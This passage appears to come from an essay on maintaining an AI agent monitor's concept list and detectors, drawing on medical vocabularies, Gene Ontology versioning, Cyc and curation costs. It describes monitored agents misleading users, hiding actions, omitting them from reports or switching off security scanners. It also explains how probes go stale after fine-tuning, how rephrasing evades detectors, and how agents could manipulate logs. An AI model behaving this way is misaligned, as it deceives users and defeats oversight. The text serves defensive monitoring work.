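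Each concept also needs an identifier, and Cimino's rule is that the identifier should carry no meaning. Some codes show a concept's place in the hierarchy, so that 1280 falls under 1200, which falls under 1000. A decimal code of this kind allows only ten concepts at each level, can't show that a concept belongs under two others, and becomes wrong if maintainers move the concept. "SECURITY-CREDENTIAL-03" would also become wrong if the company later moved the entry to permissions. A plain number such as C-0017 avoids these problems, as long as nobody reuses the number for another concept. The latest version of the World Health Organization's disease classification follows the same principle and gives each entry an identifier that will never change, according to *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure*.

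These rules do not prevent old and new codes from overlapping. Cimino describes a vocabulary in which a doctor records "pneumonia" and adds "left lower lobe" as a detail. If the maintainers later add the single concept "left lower lobe pneumonia", a search for that concept alone misses the earlier patients. The maintainers need to record that the two forms mean the same thing. If the company adds "Uses a colleague's credential" as a narrower entry, a search for it should also return older cases of "Uses a credential it was not given" whose notes mention a colleague.

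Barry Smith argued in *From concepts to clinical reality* (2006) that vocabularies built on "concepts" fail to connect their terms to anything in the world, so a permanent definition can still describe nothing real. Cimino (2006) replied that a vocabulary needs both concepts and the real kinds of thing that Smith wanted, and that the two can coexist. Both points apply to a monitor's concept list. Permanent definitions keep last year's codes readable, but they do not show that an entry was worth having. The team has to check that against real sessions.

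### How "other" changes meaning by itself

Cimino also rejected entries labelled "not elsewhere classified", which cover whatever the rest of the list does not. Such an entry can be defined only by exclusion, so its meaning depends on every other entry. When maintainers add a more specific entry, the "not elsewhere classified" entry becomes narrower, even though its wording stays the same.

Suppose the company's list contains "Other unsafe change", and the agents do the same 20 things every month that fall outside the named entries. In nine cases they switch off a security scanner, in six they loosen access permissions, and the other five have nothing in common. The team then adds one named entry in each of the next two versions:

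| Version | New named entry | Cases left in "Other unsafe change" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 20 |
| 2 | Switches off a security scanner | 11 |
| 3 | Loosens access permissions | 5 |

A chart of "Other unsafe change" would show a fall of 75%, even though the agents' behavior had not changed. If the team later retired the scanner entry, the residual count would rise again. A classifier trained on version 1's residual cases would also keep flagging scanner cases as "other" after they had their own entry.

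Reviewers still need a way to say that no entry fits, or the team won't learn about gaps. The team can record "no entry fits" as a coding result, not as a concept on the list, and store it with the list's version number and a short description of the case. The version number keeps the result's meaning fixed when the list changes. When the team adds an entry, it can search these descriptions for earlier examples.

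A general entry is safer than a residual one because its definition stays the same when the team adds narrower entries below it. Cimino distinguishes the residual label "not elsewhere classified" from "not otherwise specified", which means only that the coder added no further detail. "Uses a credential it was not given" can serve as a general entry for cases in which the log does not show where the credential came from. The entry's count may still fall as reviewers begin to choose the narrower entries, so analysts should count it together with everything under it.

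### What changes to the Gene Ontology did to published results

Researchers have measured the effect of a changing list most thoroughly for the Gene Ontology. Tomczak and colleagues found little overlap between old and new results for diseases. Jacobson and colleagues ran a much larger test with GOtrack, a database they built from 206 monthly versions of the ontology and the matching annotations.

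They took 2,573 published lists of human genes, mostly from experiments. They ran an enrichment analysis on each list twice, once with the ontology and annotations from around the time of publication and once with those from January 2018. As a baseline for similarity, they compared the old result for one list with the new result for an unrelated list. They counted a list as stable if its own two results were more similar to each other than 95% of these mismatched pairs were.

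| Age of the published list | Lists | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 years | 640 | 71% |
| 10 to 12 years | 960 | 55% |
| 12 to 16 years | 973 | 38% |
| All | 2,573 | 53% |

"Stable" here means only that the new result is still recognisable as coming from the same experiment. A biologist might still draw different conclusions from it. Some lists met this standard with a Jaccard index close to 0.01, where 1 means identical results. But the index exaggerates the instability, because the average number of significant terms per list rose from 21 to 110. Even if all 21 original terms had survived, the index would have been only 21/110, or 0.19. Jacobson and colleagues tried six variants of the measure and got broadly similar findings.

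They also looked for predictors of unstable lists and found only weak ones. Lists containing heavily annotated genes tended to be slightly less stable, perhaps because curators revise those genes more often. In a monitor, then, the familiar concepts with the most coded cases may not be the safest to compare over time.

Some annotations disappeared and came back. ACTC1 is a gene for a protein in heart muscle, and one of its annotations was "apoptosis", a form of programmed cell death. This annotation appeared and disappeared repeatedly in 2007 and 2008, each time from an automatic method without a curator's review. In June 2008 it returned with a curator's approval and stayed for more than nine years, during which the term was renamed "apoptotic process". It disappeared again in December 2017. A biologist who looked up the gene in some months of 2008 would have found no link to cell death,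 although the biology had not changed.

Other jumps came from routine cleanup. In March 2012 the average number of annotations that curators had attached directly to each gene fell sharply in all nine species in GOtrack. The total including inferred annotations hardly changed. Jacobson and colleagues think the maintainers had removed redundant entries that software could infer from more specific ones. If a company cleaned up its coded sessions in this way, incidents would appear to fall unless its charts also counted inferred codes.

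Users often don't know which version they are using. DAVID, a very popular enrichment tool, went almost seven years without updating its annotations, and Jacobson and colleagues were struck by the lack of outcry. In *Exploring the Evolution of the Gene Ontology*, Chen, Takes and colleagues found a more consequential case in a highly cited 2020 paper on the virus that causes COVID-19. That paper identified human proteins that interact with each viral protein and used the Gene Ontology to interpret them. It reported the version of its analysis tool but not of the ontology, which dated from 2017.

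Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with later versions and compared the 20 most significant terms for each of 17 viral proteins. Between the 2017 and 2023 versions, the Jaccard index was below 0.5 for 13 of the proteins. For the protein Nsp9, it was 0.025, so the two sets of 20 shared only one term. The 2023 version was not available for the original analysis. With the version from March 2020, close to publication, 13 of the 20 terms for Nsp9 would have been the same, so much of the difference came from what biologists learned afterwards.

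### Why a changed result may be no worse

Groß, Hartung and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of ontology evolution on functional analyses*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They reanalysed two sets of genes apparently favoured by natural selection, one in primates and one in rodents, and compared the results under the 2007 and 2010 versions of the ontology. They first measured the overlap between individual terms on a scale where 1 means identical. Then they grouped significant terms directly linked in the ontology and counted a group as stable if it shared at least one term with a group in the other version.

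| Genes | Stability of single terms | Stability of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | 0.81 | 1 |
| Rodents | 0.52 | 0.875 |
| 50 simulated sets, on average | 0.52 to 0.63 | About 0.7 |

The range in the last row covers two tests, one starting from each version. Much of the apparent instability came from swaps between closely related terms, which would not change a biologist's interpretation. Many terms also appeared or dropped out because their statistical score moved slightly across the significance threshold. A monitor's detectors have thresholds too, so a session may gain or lose an alarm after an update even though its score has barely changed.

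However, the grouped measure can count a group as stable even when it has changed substantially. One large group of rodent terms about responses to stimuli lost 13 terms and split in two, but both parts counted as stable because each still overlapped with the original group. The versions were also only three years apart, while most of the lists in the GOtrack study were more than nine years old. The two studies are compatible if results keep their broad subject for a few years but lose their detail much sooner. The company can expect its count for "Misleads the user" to be more stable across small revisions than the counts for the concepts inside it.

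Results can also change because the ontology has improved. Influenza research eventually gave the Gene Ontology enough annotations to reveal the response to interferon-gamma, which made the result more accurate. *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* (Pitarch, Chagoyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Clarke and colleagues that used experiments whose correct interpretation experts already knew. Later versions of the ontology performed better on them, though the study covered only the parts of the ontology relevant to those experiments. The review also describes deliberate expansions, such as one in 2011 that raised the number of terms for heart development from 12 to 280 and let biologists see distinctions that no earlier version could express.

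According to Chen and colleagues, the share of human annotations based on experimental evidence rose from 29.5% to 55% between 2015 and 2021, while the share assigned automatically by software fell. In one month of 2016, almost 90,000 annotations disappeared, consistent with a documented decision to drop those for unreviewed proteins. This removal probably made the annotations more reliable, though it would look alarming on a chart of stability. Jacobson and colleagues are less confident about the general trend. They think the back-and-forth changes suggest that some revisions are not improvements, and that an older, simpler version might sometimes serve an analyst better.

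Someone has to look at the affected cases to find out whether a change is an improvement, because a similarity score can't show this. If a new version of the company's list gives 40 sessions a different code, a reviewer can read all 40 in a day or two and judge which code is better for each.

### When the model changes and the detector does not

A probe reads a model's internal activations, so it depends on the model more closely than any written rule does. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested what happens when developers update a model but not its probes. Duan trained simple probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that are actually unsafe rather than ones that only sound unsafe. He then updated the models in up to 12 ways and ran the original probes on the updated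 versions.

Some of the updates were quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision so that it needs fewer resources to run. The others were fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. For fine-tuning, Duan used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. Testing the updates with probes at six depths and five versions of each probe gave 2,520 conditions. He counted a drop in AUC of at least 0.05 as large, and a probe with a final AUC below 0.70 as unusable.

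| Update | Conditions | Large drop | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, with the added weights kept separate | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, with the added weights merged into the model | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, and it apparently also leaves most of the activations a probe reads nearly unchanged. The second and third rows are almost identical because they involve the same trained weights, which shows that training, not the way the model was served, caused the damage.

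The four kinds of probe differed greatly. The table below combines all the updates, and its last column gives the median change in the share of positive cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| What the probe detects | Median AUC before | Large drop | Change in share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | 57% | −7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 36% | −10 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21% | −12 points |
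| Really unsafe requests | 0.99 | 8% | −3 points |

Privacy probes degraded most. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow feature that training can easily displace, and notes that some of the fine-tuning had directly changed how the model handled such information. This direct change can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on refusals did little harm to the probe for unsafe requests.

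Checking AUC alone can miss a drop in detection at strict thresholds. The high-stakes probes' median AUC fell by only 0.014, but at a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of cases they caught fell by 12 percentage points. The 12-point figure is rough because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1% rate allows only one false alarm. Reusing the old model's threshold could give even worse results, because the false-alarm rate might no longer be 1%.

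The information that the probes needed was usually still in the model. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The old probes failed because the information had moved to a different direction in the activations. He therefore tried to move it back. He ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and found a transformation *A* that turned the new activations *x*′ into approximately the old ones *x*:

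*A x*′ ≈ *x*.

The original probe then takes *A x*′ as input instead of *x*′. Of the 216 conditions tested, 105 needed no repair, and this method repaired the other 111 without new labels. When Duan deliberately paired the wrong prompts, the probes got worse, so the improvement came from matching the two models.

A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought it back above 0.70. This is a low bar, and the results were much better. Privacy probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The method requires activations from the old model, so a company that uses probes should store some before it switches that model off.

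Duan also trained a program to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before the new model was tested. The program could help a team decide what to check first. But when he tested it on a model it had not learned from, it did only slightly better than a table of past averages, and he warns against using it instead of testing.

The results are strong evidence that fine-tuning can break a probe without any visible sign, but weak evidence about how often this happens. Both models are small, with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The 2,520 conditions also overlap heavily, because the main fine-tuning results come from only four training runs per model. Every updated model kept its original architecture. A company that replaces its agent's model with a new generation makes a much larger change, and Duan's repair may not work after it.

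The invented company's own detectors read text and logs, so they cannot go stale in this way, but they can still get worse with a new model. If the old model wrote "all tests pass" and the new one writes "everything is green", a detector tuned on the first phrase may miss the second. Replacing the language model behind a detector can also change its alarm rate.

### A release procedure

The company can handle both kinds of change with one procedure. It begins when someone proposes a change and logs the reason for it. Kirsten, Gross and colleagues (2011), in *GOMMA*, describe an economical way to store the result. Their system keeps each concept once, with the date it came into use and the date it went out of use, and can rebuild the list for any day by selecting the concepts that were valid then. The company's log for May might read:

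| ID | Name | Valid from | Retired | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-0017 | Hides an action from the user | 1 January | 1 May | Error: the name and the rule disagreed |
| C-0041 | Leaves an action out of its report | 1 May | | Replaces C-0017 |
| C-0042 | Switches off a security scanner | 1 May | | Knowledge: reviewers found cases from January on |

When a rule is reworded, the log should likewise keep the old wording with its dates. Anyone who wants to restore a retired entry should first have to answer the reason given for retiring it. This would not prevent every reversal like the one that affected "apoptosis", but people would know when they were reversing an earlier decision.

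Before the release, the team reruns stored cases under both versions of the list. Groß and colleagues recommend this kind of test to the Gene Ontology's curators, so they can see how a planned change would affect people's results. A reviewer reads the sessions whose codes differ and decides whether the new codes are better. If many are worse, the team revises the rule and repeats the test.

The same stored sessions can explain the jump from 20 to 36. The team applies the old list and the new list to the logs of both months, and counts the sessions in which an agent misled its user:

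| Sessions | Old list | New list |
|---|---|---|
| April, old model | 20 | 30 |
| May, new model | 24 | 36 |

The raw count rose 80%, from 20 to 36, but the rise is only 20% with either list held constant, so most of it came from the broader concept. The remaining rise could be chance, since a month with 30 expected cases will have 36 or more about one time in six. The team should check June's figures before blaming the new model.

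The company can make this comparison only if its logs record enough to apply the new rule to old sessions. The results are easier to interpret if the list and the model change at different times. The company can't always choose when its supplier withdraws a model, but it can postpone its own revisions by a month. If it releases revisions on the first of the month, each monthly count uses a single version.

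Next, if the list has changed, the team needs to retest the detectors for new and reworded concepts, and for neighbouring concepts whose cases may now belong elsewhere. After fine-tuning or a new model, it needs to retest all the detectors. Duan recommends at least a quick check after quantization too, since about 2% of the quantization conditions still showed a large drop. Old positive cases are a useful start, but they show how the old model misbehaved, so the team should also code the new model's runs on stored tasks.

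To set thresholds for the new model, the company needs fresh harmless sessions from it, about 3,000 for a false-alarm limit of 0.1%. If the company first sends a tenth of its sessions to the new model, it will collect that many in nine days. Until then, the old thresholds are only a guess, and reviewers should read a random sample of the new model's sessions as well as those that raise alarms.

Finally, the team publishes the differences. *How do Ontology Mappings Change in the Life Sciences?* (Gross, Hartung and colleagues, 2012) sorts changes into additions, removals and revisions, which include splitting, merging and moving concepts. In that study, revisions both created and broke links to other ontologies, while additions mostly created them. Revisions therefore need the fullest explanation. For each one, the company's release note should list the groups, dashboards and alarms that use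 the concept, and give the concept's count for the last month under both versions.

How often to release a new version is partly a matter of judgement. In *Release Early, Release Often*, Meroño-Peñuela, Guéret and Schlobach (2015) studied 139 vocabularies and found that past versions help to predict which concepts will change next. They argue for frequent releases, partly because a longer and more regular history improves such predictions. Small releases also make it easier to trace an odd result to one change. But each release obliges everyone who uses the list to read the note and check their own figures, and some will put it off, as DAVID's maintainers did. The company should therefore print the version of the list and the name of the watched model beside every count, so that a manager comparing April with May can see that both had changed.

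## What it costs to build the list and keep it working

The invented company's managers will want to know how much staff time the release procedure takes before they approve it. The older projects published far less about their costs than about their errors, and most of the figures are round totals that do not separate building a list from maintaining it. Managers can use these figures to see which parts of the work people underestimate, but the figures are too rough for setting a budget.

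### Cyc's plan and its bill

Lenat's team knew that Cyc would be a large project. An early estimate was 350 person-years (a person-year is one person working full time for a year) and 250,000 rules, according to the University of Mannheim's lecture slides *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025). Cyc ultimately took 2,000 person-years and $200 million to reach 30 million assertions, according to a history of the project that Yuxi Liu published on Liu's own website, which *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes and links to.

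| Figures for Cyc | Person-years | Cost | Rules or assertions | Per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early estimate | 350 | Not given | 250,000 | About 700 |
| Lenat, 1995 | 100 | Not given | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Mannheim slides, for 2017 | 1,000 | $120 million | 21 million | 21,000 |
| Liu, 2025 | 2,000 | $200 million | 30 million | 15,000 |

The last row works out to $100,000 per person-year and a little under $7 per assertion. Lenat and Marcus also give 2,000 person-years, which is hard to reconcile with the 2017 total. They describe a project of about 50 people, who would have added about 300 person-years between 2017 and 2023, not the 1,000 that the two totals imply. Either one total is wrong or the two count different staff. Liu pieced the numbers together from talks, articles and archived web pages because Cycorp released so few. The figure of 15,000 assertions per person-year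 could easily be wrong by half.

Cyc ended up with 120 times as many assertions as the early estimate, for less than six times the effort, so the team wrote assertions faster than expected but needed far more of them. In the early 1980s the team thought that about a million handwritten axioms would be enough for the program to start learning by reading in the mid-1990s. Cyc reached a million by 1995, but the team kept writing assertions by hand for decades. Hiring more people would not have helped much, since Cycorp's experiments with larger teams generally lowered total output.

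Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring. One general statement that occupations rarely overlap replaced a million rules such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". A team that wrote all million rules would have had a much lower cost per assertion but a worse product. Cost per concept is just as misleading for a monitor. If the invented company splits its credential entry into three, each entry looks cheaper to write, but the team has three detectors to test instead of one.

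### Three teams encode the same chemistry

Project Halo allows a fairer comparison, because three teams encoded the same material and their programs were tested on the same exam. In 2002 Vulcan, the investment company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, hired Cycorp, Ontoprise (a German firm) and a group led by the research institute SRI International. Each team had four months to turn 70 pages of a chemistry textbook into formal logic. The exam had 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement exam, which American high school students take for college credit. The teams translated the questions into logic themselves, and three chemistry professors marked the answers.

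Most of the professors' correctness marks were above 40%, close to the average for human candidates. SRI's program did slightly better than Ontoprise's, which did slightly better than Cycorp's. Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo* puts the cost at $10,000 per page, or $700,000 for the 70 pages. That figure comes from a wiki, and it is unclear whether it covers one team or all three, so it is only a rough order of magnitude.

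Cycorp had the largest head start, with 6,000 concepts from the public version of Cyc and another 8,000 from the full version. Ontoprise started from scratch, wrote 41 concepts and 345 axioms for answering questions, and still scored higher. Cycorp lost some marks because its program sometimes returned several options when it could not prove one in a multiple-choice question, and those answers earned no marks. Even allowing for that, the thousands of existing concepts saved Cycorp less work than one would expect from their number. A company that buys a ready-made list of 500 agent behaviours should expect to do most of the work of fitting it to its own sessions.

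The teams later traced every lost mark to a cause. According to Semantic MediaWiki, the main cause was that the engineers who wrote the logic didn't understand enough chemistry. SRI had employed four chemists, who condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page summary of terms and laws before anyone encoded them. SRI also worked backwards from sample questions and ran its tests daily, so the chemists may not account for its whole lead.

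Testing against questions also made a large difference at Ontoprise. Its first version, written from the textbook, could handle about 30% of the sample questions, and revision raised this to about 70%. The invented company should therefore have programmers who use the agents help write the rules, and should budget time for revising the rules against real sessions as well as for writing the first draft.

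### What it costs to code one article

Curators of EcoCyc, a database about the bacterium *E. coli*, read research articles and record the findings. Karp (2016), in *How much does curation cost?*, divided the $2.1 million spent on curation over five years by the 9,606 articles added in that time and got $219 per article. This is the best-documented cost figure for any of these projects, because Karp explains what went into it.

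The $219 includes the curators' managers but leaves out quality assurance, software, running the website and helping users. Two of the curators worked in Mexico and Australia, where costs to the project were lower, and Karp estimates that an American university would have spent about $320. The work is also more elaborate than most coding, because EcoCyc's curators fill in about 350 kinds of field and write short reviews of genes.

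Karp, who works on EcoCyc, was responding to officials at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) who thought curation was expensive. If an average research project costs $250,000 and yields one article, curating that article adds 0.088% to the cost. That is a good argument that curation is worth paying for, but it doesn't make curation easy to fund, because the laboratory that benefits and the database that does the work have separate budgets. A monitor can have the same problem if the safety team pays for labelling that mostly prevents accidents in other departments.

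### Estimating effort from size

ONTOCOM, a cost model that Elena Simperl and colleagues introduced in 2006, borrows its form from models that estimate the cost of software:

effort = *A* × size^*α* × *M*₁ × *M*₂ × … × *M*ₖ.

Effort is measured in person-months, and size in thousands of concepts, relations and axioms. *A* is a constant fitted to past projects. Each *M* is a multiplier for one feature of the project, such as a difficult subject, experienced staff or the reuse of an existing ontology. A multiplier of 1.3 raises the estimate by 30%, and one of 0.8 lowers it by 20%.

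The exponent *α* determines how effort grows with the size of the list. If *α* is 1, doubling the list doubles the effort. If people get faster as they learn, *α* can fall below 1, and at 0.8 doubling the list raises the effort by 74%. If each new concept has to fit with more old ones, *α* can rise above 1, and at 1.2 doubling the list raises the effort by 130%. Simperl and colleagues fitted the model first to 36 projects and later to a larger survey. The first fit suggested that builders learn quickly, so large ontologies take less effort per concept. Cyc's totals for 1995 and 2025 also suggest less effort per concept at larger sizes, with an exponent of about 0.88, though those totals may be unreliable.

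Thirty-six projects are few for a model with many multipliers, and people who report their effort from memory often get it wrong. A larger problem for a monitor is that the formula covers only the cost of building an ontology, while most of the company's costs will come from reading cases. Writing forty concepts with a paragraph of rules each takes a few weeks. The cost of reading depends on how many cases the company needs and how often it needs new ones.

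### The invented company's hours

Suppose the team collects 300 cases for each of its 40 concepts, two reviewers read every case, and a reading takes three minutes. The first round of labelling takes

40 × 300 × 2 × 3 / 60 = 1,200 hours.

Most of those cases will have to be near misses, ordinary sessions and staged examples, because the listed conduct is so rare.

Now suppose that the supplier updates the agents' model six times a year, and that after each update the team checks 100 new cases per concept. That takes

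40 × 100 × 2 × 3 × 6 / 60 = 2,400 hours a year.

Rerunning the detectors on stored cases adds no reading. If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, the first labelling takes two thirds of one employee's time for a year, and the rechecking takes the time of one and a third employees every year. A manager who approves the project based only on the 1,200 hours of first labelling has accounted for just 14% of the total over three years.

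Because the formula multiplies its terms, doubling any of them doubles the answer. What matters is how far each could plausibly be from the team's guess:

| Assumption | Low value | Hours a year | High value | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per reading | 1 | 800 | 15 | 12,000 |
| New cases per concept | 30 | 720 | 300 | 7,200 |
| Updates a year | 2 | 800 | 12 | 4,800 |
| Number of concepts | 20 | 1,200 | 60 | 3,600 |
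| Readers per case | 1 | 1,200 | 3 | 3,600 |

Reading time affects the cost most. A reviewer may need one minute to check a single claim against a short extract from the log, and 15 minutes to decide whether a user gave permission somewhere in a long session. These figures are guesses, but the team can time 50 readings to get measurements before it asks for funding. It can also shorten the readings by building a tool that shows reviewers the relevant command and the user's messages instead of the whole log.

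Checking fewer cases also saves money, but it makes the results less precise. If a detector catches 80 of 100 real cases, its true rate is probably between 71% and 87%. If it catches 24 of 30, the range is 63% to 90%, which is too wide for the team to tell whether a detector that used to catch 90% has become worse. One compromise is to check 100 cases per concept after the two largest updates of the year and 30 after the other four, which takes 1,280 hours instead of 2,400. The company could also keep the full check for the concepts that can stop a session.

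These figures leave out the time spent reading flagged sessions. The 40 detectors could flag roughly 4,000 sessions each month. Reading them all, at ten minutes each, would take 8,000 hours a year, more than three times as long as the rechecking. Reading only the 290 or so that remain after a language model's second check takes 580 hours. The team should therefore find out how many alarms its thresholds produce before it cuts back on labels, because labels that allow it to set better thresholds may save more time than they take to make.

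### How much of the work a language model can take over

In *Can we replace curation with information extraction software?*, published in 2016, before modern language models, Karp concluded that software could not replace curators. Programs that extracted a single kind of relation from biology articles had error rates between 23% and 68%, while EcoCyc's curators had an error rate of 1.4%. The comparison is unfair to the programs because their rates include missed facts as well as wrong ones, while the curators' rate is only the share of their entries that were wrong. The Gene Ontology curators in Camon and colleagues' test missed more than a quarter of the valid terms, and scoring them the same way as the programs would give an error rate of about 18%.

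Karp also argued that speeding up one task saves little if the task is a small part of curation. This still holds, although the programs he reviewed are obsolete. One tool picked out sentences about where in the cell a protein is found and filled in a form for the curator to approve. With it, curators of a slime mould database did this task 2.5 times as fast, and curators of a plant database did it ten times as fast. But a curator who has to record other facts from the same article must still read most of it. If the task takes 5% of curation time, making it 2.5 times as fast saves 3% of the total. Karp also considered a program to sort incoming articles. EcoCyc spent four hours a month on sorting, so a program that took a month to write would need about three years to save that much time.

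Reading cases is a much larger part of the invented company's work, so a model could save more time there. Suppose a language model labels all 24,000 new cases a year, and people read only the 20% it marks as uncertain and a random tenth of the rest, with one reader per case. That comes to 6,720 readings, which would take 336 hours a year instead of 2,400.

However, the random check covers only eight cases per concept after each update. If the model mislabels 10% of the cases for one concept, there is a 43% chance that none of those eight will show it. The check can estimate the model's average accuracy over the whole list, but it is poor at finding a single concept that the model often mislabels. If the same model is used for labelling and for the detector, both may make the same errors, which would inflate the detector's score. The team should give the extra checks to its most dangerous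 concepts and use a different model for labelling.

In Li and colleagues' tests of coding agents, cheap automatic labels cut the number of reliable labels needed by 71%, though the method had to examine almost three times as many sessions. Training a detector on generated examples, as GAVEL does, or repairing a probe by Duan's method also reduces the need for human labelling.

When reviewers disagree about what a user's words allowed, a model can set out the arguments on each side, but the company still has to decide what to permit. The 2,400 hours did not include settling these disputes. If the two reviewers differ on 20% of the 24,000 cases and a third person spends six minutes on each, that adds 480 hours a year. A team that replaces its reviewers with a model may see fewer disputes without having made any unclear rules clearer, because nobody is left to disagree with the model.

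Someone also has to revise the rules, fix the logs, connect new detectors to the agents' software and explain each release to its users. If reading cases makes up 60% of the budget, cutting that part by 86% saves about half of the total. That could decide whether a small company can afford a monitor, but the company would still have a permanent cost.

### Who pays for upkeep

O'Hare and colleagues explain that drug companies pay for MedDRA through subscriptions that rise with annual turnover, while regulators, academics and healthcare providers get the vocabulary free. The law requires many of these companies to use MedDRA, so they cannot easily cancel, which gives its maintainers a steady income.

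Countries pay for SNOMED CT through membership fees to SNOMED International. A government that has built the vocabulary into its hospitals' records would find it hard to leave. Countries that have not joined have to make their own arrangements. Both vocabularies depend on customers who need them maintained.

The Gene Ontology has relied mainly on research grants, which are less secure. In 2016, several NIH institutes proposed ending their funding for biological databases over four years. Oliver et al. (2016) objected that this would save only an estimated 0.37% of the biomedical research budget. The funders suggested that databases could merge or charge subscriptions. Subscriptions would suit the Gene Ontology less well than MedDRA, because biologists aren't legally required to use it, and those who couldn't pay would lose access or use old copies.

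Volunteers have not been a reliable substitute for professional curators. Karp (2016), in *Crowd-sourcing and author submission as alternatives to professional curation*, reviewed 20 years of attempts and concluded that crowd-sourced curation had not been a successful model for biological databases. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, hope that a community can build a successor to Cyc. Their project could run into the same problem, because people will often contribute an interesting new entry but few volunteer to recheck 100 old cases.

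A single company backed Cyc for most of its history, and most AI monitors also have a single company behind them. One owner can change the list quickly, without negotiating, but everyone else who uses it depends on that owner's priorities. Cycorp gave away a subset called OpenCyc from 2001 until 2017, when it stopped distributing it and left users with a vocabulary that nobody maintained. A company that builds its monitor on a supplier's free list should keep its own copy of the rules and labelled cases.

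Separate lists also repeat the same work. If ten companies each label cases for the same 40 concepts, they spend 12,000 hours on work that one company could do in 1,200. They could share the rules immediately, but they would have to remove confidential code from the labelled cases before sharing those, which takes time. Rechecking is harder to share because each company's agents do different work with different tools. But if several companies use the same model, its supplier could run one set of test tasks for each update and publish the labelled results. Each customer would then only need to check what is specific to its own sessions. Only the supplier knows about an update in advance, so it could do this work before customers' detectors start to fail.

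## What a fixed list cannot specify for advanced systems

The invented company's list can name only conduct that somebody was able to describe, however much the company spends on upkeep. The gaps found so far were easy to fill once a reviewer noticed them. Nobody had thought to list "Switches off a security scanner", but anyone on the team could have explained why it mattered. An advanced AI system might create a harder problem if it learns to divide up the world in ways that people don't. It may then act on a distinction that nobody at the company has thought of or has a word for, so nobody there could write a rule about it.

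The Good-Turing estimate doesn't measure the risk from types of incident that reviewers have no concept for, because it counts a type only after a reviewer has recognised it. Without the concept, a reviewer will put the incident under a familiar entry or pass it as harmless.

### When a better model of the world drops the old terms

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) is an early account of this mismatch in an agent's own goals. De Blanc uses "ontology" to mean the agent's model of its environment, including the environment's possible states. Programmers define the agent's goal in terms of that model. If the agent later adopts a better model, the goal may refer to things that the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

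One example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It models the world with classical physics, so its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. It no longer has a definite way to tell good states from bad ones, even though it hasn't disobeyed or forgotten anything.

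De Blanc proposes translating the new model's states into the old model's states with a function φ, which maps each new state to an old state or to probabilities over several old states. If the goal *U* gives a value to each old state, the agent can value a new state *s* as the average of *U*(φ(*s*)). To choose φ, a program searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

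The test case was an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The table shows the best translation from ten runs of the search. The last column applies that translation to a goal de Blanc did not try, standing in the second location from the left.

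| New location | Matching old location | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal about the right end stays the same, because the agent can see when it has reached an end. The other goal becomes less precise, because the middle locations all look alike. Entries on a monitor's list differ in the same way. A log can show that an agent deleted a file, but whether it "hides an action from the user" depends partly on things that nobody can observe directly.

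A corridor with five locations is weak evidence about real AI systems, and de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. He also considers stating goals only in terms of what the agent senses, because its sensors stay the same when its model changes. The objection is that sensor readings only stand in for the outcome people want, and the agent may learn to manipulate them. Rules that refer only to log entries would also survive a change in the agent's model, but log entries are stand-ins too, and the agent may learn to manipulate them.

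A monitored agent's concepts may change while the monitor's list stays fixed, so the monitor's owner has to translate between them. A probe is one such translation, from a model's activations to a listed concept. Duan's repair for stale probes is another, but no repair of this kind can recover a concept that the new model no longer uses.

### Chess ideas that people had no words for

The best evidence that a machine can have useful concepts experts lack comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero used and people didn't.

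Researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for directions associated with a plan, meaning a deliberate sequence of moves. They kept a direction only if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and only if another program could learn the idea from examples. They then used each remaining direction to find chess positions that illustrated it.

Four top grandmasters first chose moves in positions from three or four of these concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's calculations for those positions and tried new positions from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the number of puzzles.

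| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

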